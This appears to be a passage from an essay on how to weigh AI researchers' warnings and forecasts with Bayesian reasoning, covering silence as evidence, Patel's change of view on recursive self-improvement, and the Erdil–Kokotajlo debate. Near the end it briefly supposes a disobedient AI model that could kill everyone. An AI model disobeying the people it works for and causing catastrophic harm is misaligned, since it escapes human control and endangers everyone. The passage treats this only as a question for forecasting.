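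Shock depends on what someone expected as much as on what happened. Rahtz's shock is stronger evidence than most people's because he evaluates models for a living and presumably had a well-informed idea of what was coming. Chan's comment is also evidence about her forecasts. A good forecaster should be surprised by slow progress about as often as by fast progress. If she were equally likely to be wrong in either direction, five surprises in a row on the fast side would happen about 3% of the time. Anyone who is repeatedly surprised by fast progress should raise their forecasts until the surprises even out. But the comments contain no figures for how fast progress has been, so a reader who already knows METR's measurements learns little more about speed from people's shock.

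Silence is also evidence. In the first example, the employee would warn with probability 0.6 if the model existed and 0.3 if it didn't, so the probability of silence is 0.4 if it exists and 0.7 if it doesn't. Silence should therefore lower the reader's belief that the model exists from 30% to about 20%. People who become more worried with every warning but never less worried when an expected warning doesn't come will end up too alarmed, even if every warning is sincere.

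Silence is weaker evidence when people are less free to speak. If a strict contract cut the two probabilities of a warning to 0.02 and 0.01, silence would leave the reader's estimate at almost exactly 30%. A warning from someone who broke the contract would still have a likelihood ratio of 2. OpenAI's old exit agreements made former employees' silence uninformative in this way.

The number of people who could have spoken matters too. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and each has a 0.5% chance of resigning with a dramatic warning in a given year even if nothing unusual is happening. The chance that at least one does so is over 99%. News that someone at an AI company has resigned in alarm is therefore very weak evidence by itself. Readers also need to know how many people did so, out of how many, and what they had seen.

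### Patel changes his mind

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, had argued for a year and a half that models lacked basic learning abilities, which made them less useful. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months. He now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

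Bennington argues that an expert's change of mind can carry extra weight if it seems to come from evidence rather than bias. One of the dissertation's examples is Richard Muller, a physicist who came to accept the science of climate change after doubting it. His own team had reanalysed the temperature records, so his conversion came with new evidence. Patel isn't an AI researcher by profession, and his main reason was AI's progress in mathematics, which everybody could see. He wrote that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that three years later one had solved a Millennium problem in 88 hours.

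A reader who has already taken those results into account shouldn't count them again because they also impressed Patel. He would have seen the same results, and probably reacted in much the same way, whether or not superintelligence is coming by 2030. In Goldman's terms, he is close to a reflector of the public evidence. His essay also cites METR's study of Anthropic and the two companies' figures on how much they use AI in research, which should also be counted only once. The essay should shift the views of someone who hadn't been following mathematics, but mostly because of the news in it.

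Patel adds an argument that readers can judge for themselves. In mathematics, AI is limited if it is good mainly at problems with checkable answers, because mathematicians also want new concepts and theories. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. But AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes a model better, and they can measure that. Patel therefore thinks that trying huge numbers of small ideas will be more useful in AI research than it is in mathematics.

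Patel answered critics eleven days later in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). One of them, Cindy Wu, had objected that somebody has to define a measure before AI can improve on it, and that this is most of the work. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. His reply is more convincing for text prediction, which researchers have relied on as a measure for years, than for the general abilities he expects to follow.

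Patel knew the opposing arguments well and had defended them in public, so the fact that he found this one convincing is some evidence in its favor. But he thanks Larsen, Kokotajlo's co-author on *AI 2027*, for working with him on significant parts of the essay. That means his new view is not fully independent of the people who were already predicting an early intelligence explosion.

### Erdil's slower forecast

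Two weeks after the essay, Patel brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil gave around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

They disagree mainly about whether AI could keep speeding up its own development with a fixed supply of computing power. Erdil doesn't think the existing evidence justifies much confidence that it could. He has presumably followed the same mathematics results as Patel, so people can draw different conclusions from them.

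In odds, 20% is 0.25 and 50% is 1, so Kokotajlo's odds are at least four times Erdil's. Two independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would close a fourfold gap. The two men disagree less with each other than either does with LeCun, and both thought even the lower figure was high enough for society to need a serious plan.

The debate is also some evidence against the view that alarm comes from inside knowledge. Erdil works at a frontier AI company, while Kokotajlo left one in 2024, and Erdil has the slower forecast. Two people are too few to show how much access matters, and Google's unreleased models may be less impressive than Anthropic's. But a reader who gives Coxon extra credit for having been an insider should give Erdil some too.

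Both men made predictions that we can soon check. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online shop for video games, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated that year. If it isn't, that should count against him only a little, because he thought that outcome nearly as likely.

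### Expertise in what?

Goldman holds that people are experts in particular domains, and that their authority in one doesn't automatically extend to another. This matters for AI warnings because they often mix claims about ability, speed, danger and policy.

People who build AI deserve the most trust when they describe what it can do now, at least in work they know well. In a comment on the July statement, Dawn Song of Meta wrote that AI agents can now find and exploit weaknesses in real software, and named the two tests that show it. The results came from her own team's evaluations, and other people can rerun the tests.

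Claims about how fast AI is improving deserve somewhat less trust. Researchers who build AI see new results early, but their forecasting record is mixed, and the programmers in METR's trial misjudged even their own speed. Researchers' reports of past progress deserve more trust than their predictions, which depend on things they may know little about, such as the supply of chips.

A researcher who tests whether models obey instructions has expertise in how they fail, but whether a disobedient model could kill everyone also depends on biology, computer security and how governments respond. Goldman adds that an expert normally knows the main arguments in a field and how its leading figures have replied to them. By that standard, many AI researchers aren't experts on catastrophic risk, since most of the people in Field's survey didn't know what instrumental convergence was.

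A warning about capability should therefore change a reader's view of danger by less than it changes their view of capability. Suppose the reader from the first example thinks there is a 40% chance that the secret model, if it exists, is dangerous. Two independent warnings that the model exists raise the reader's probability that it exists from 30% to 63%, but they raise the probability that the company has a dangerous secret model only from 12% to 25%.

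Expertise in building AI is least useful for questions of policy. Christian Ryan, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, supported the July statement partly because he thought an American-backed effort was vital for "the liberties of the free world". He may be right, but training models doesn't teach anyone much about that. Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence will require a global treaty. They are worth listening to on how soon such a treaty might be needed, but a diplomat would be a better source on how to get China to sign it.
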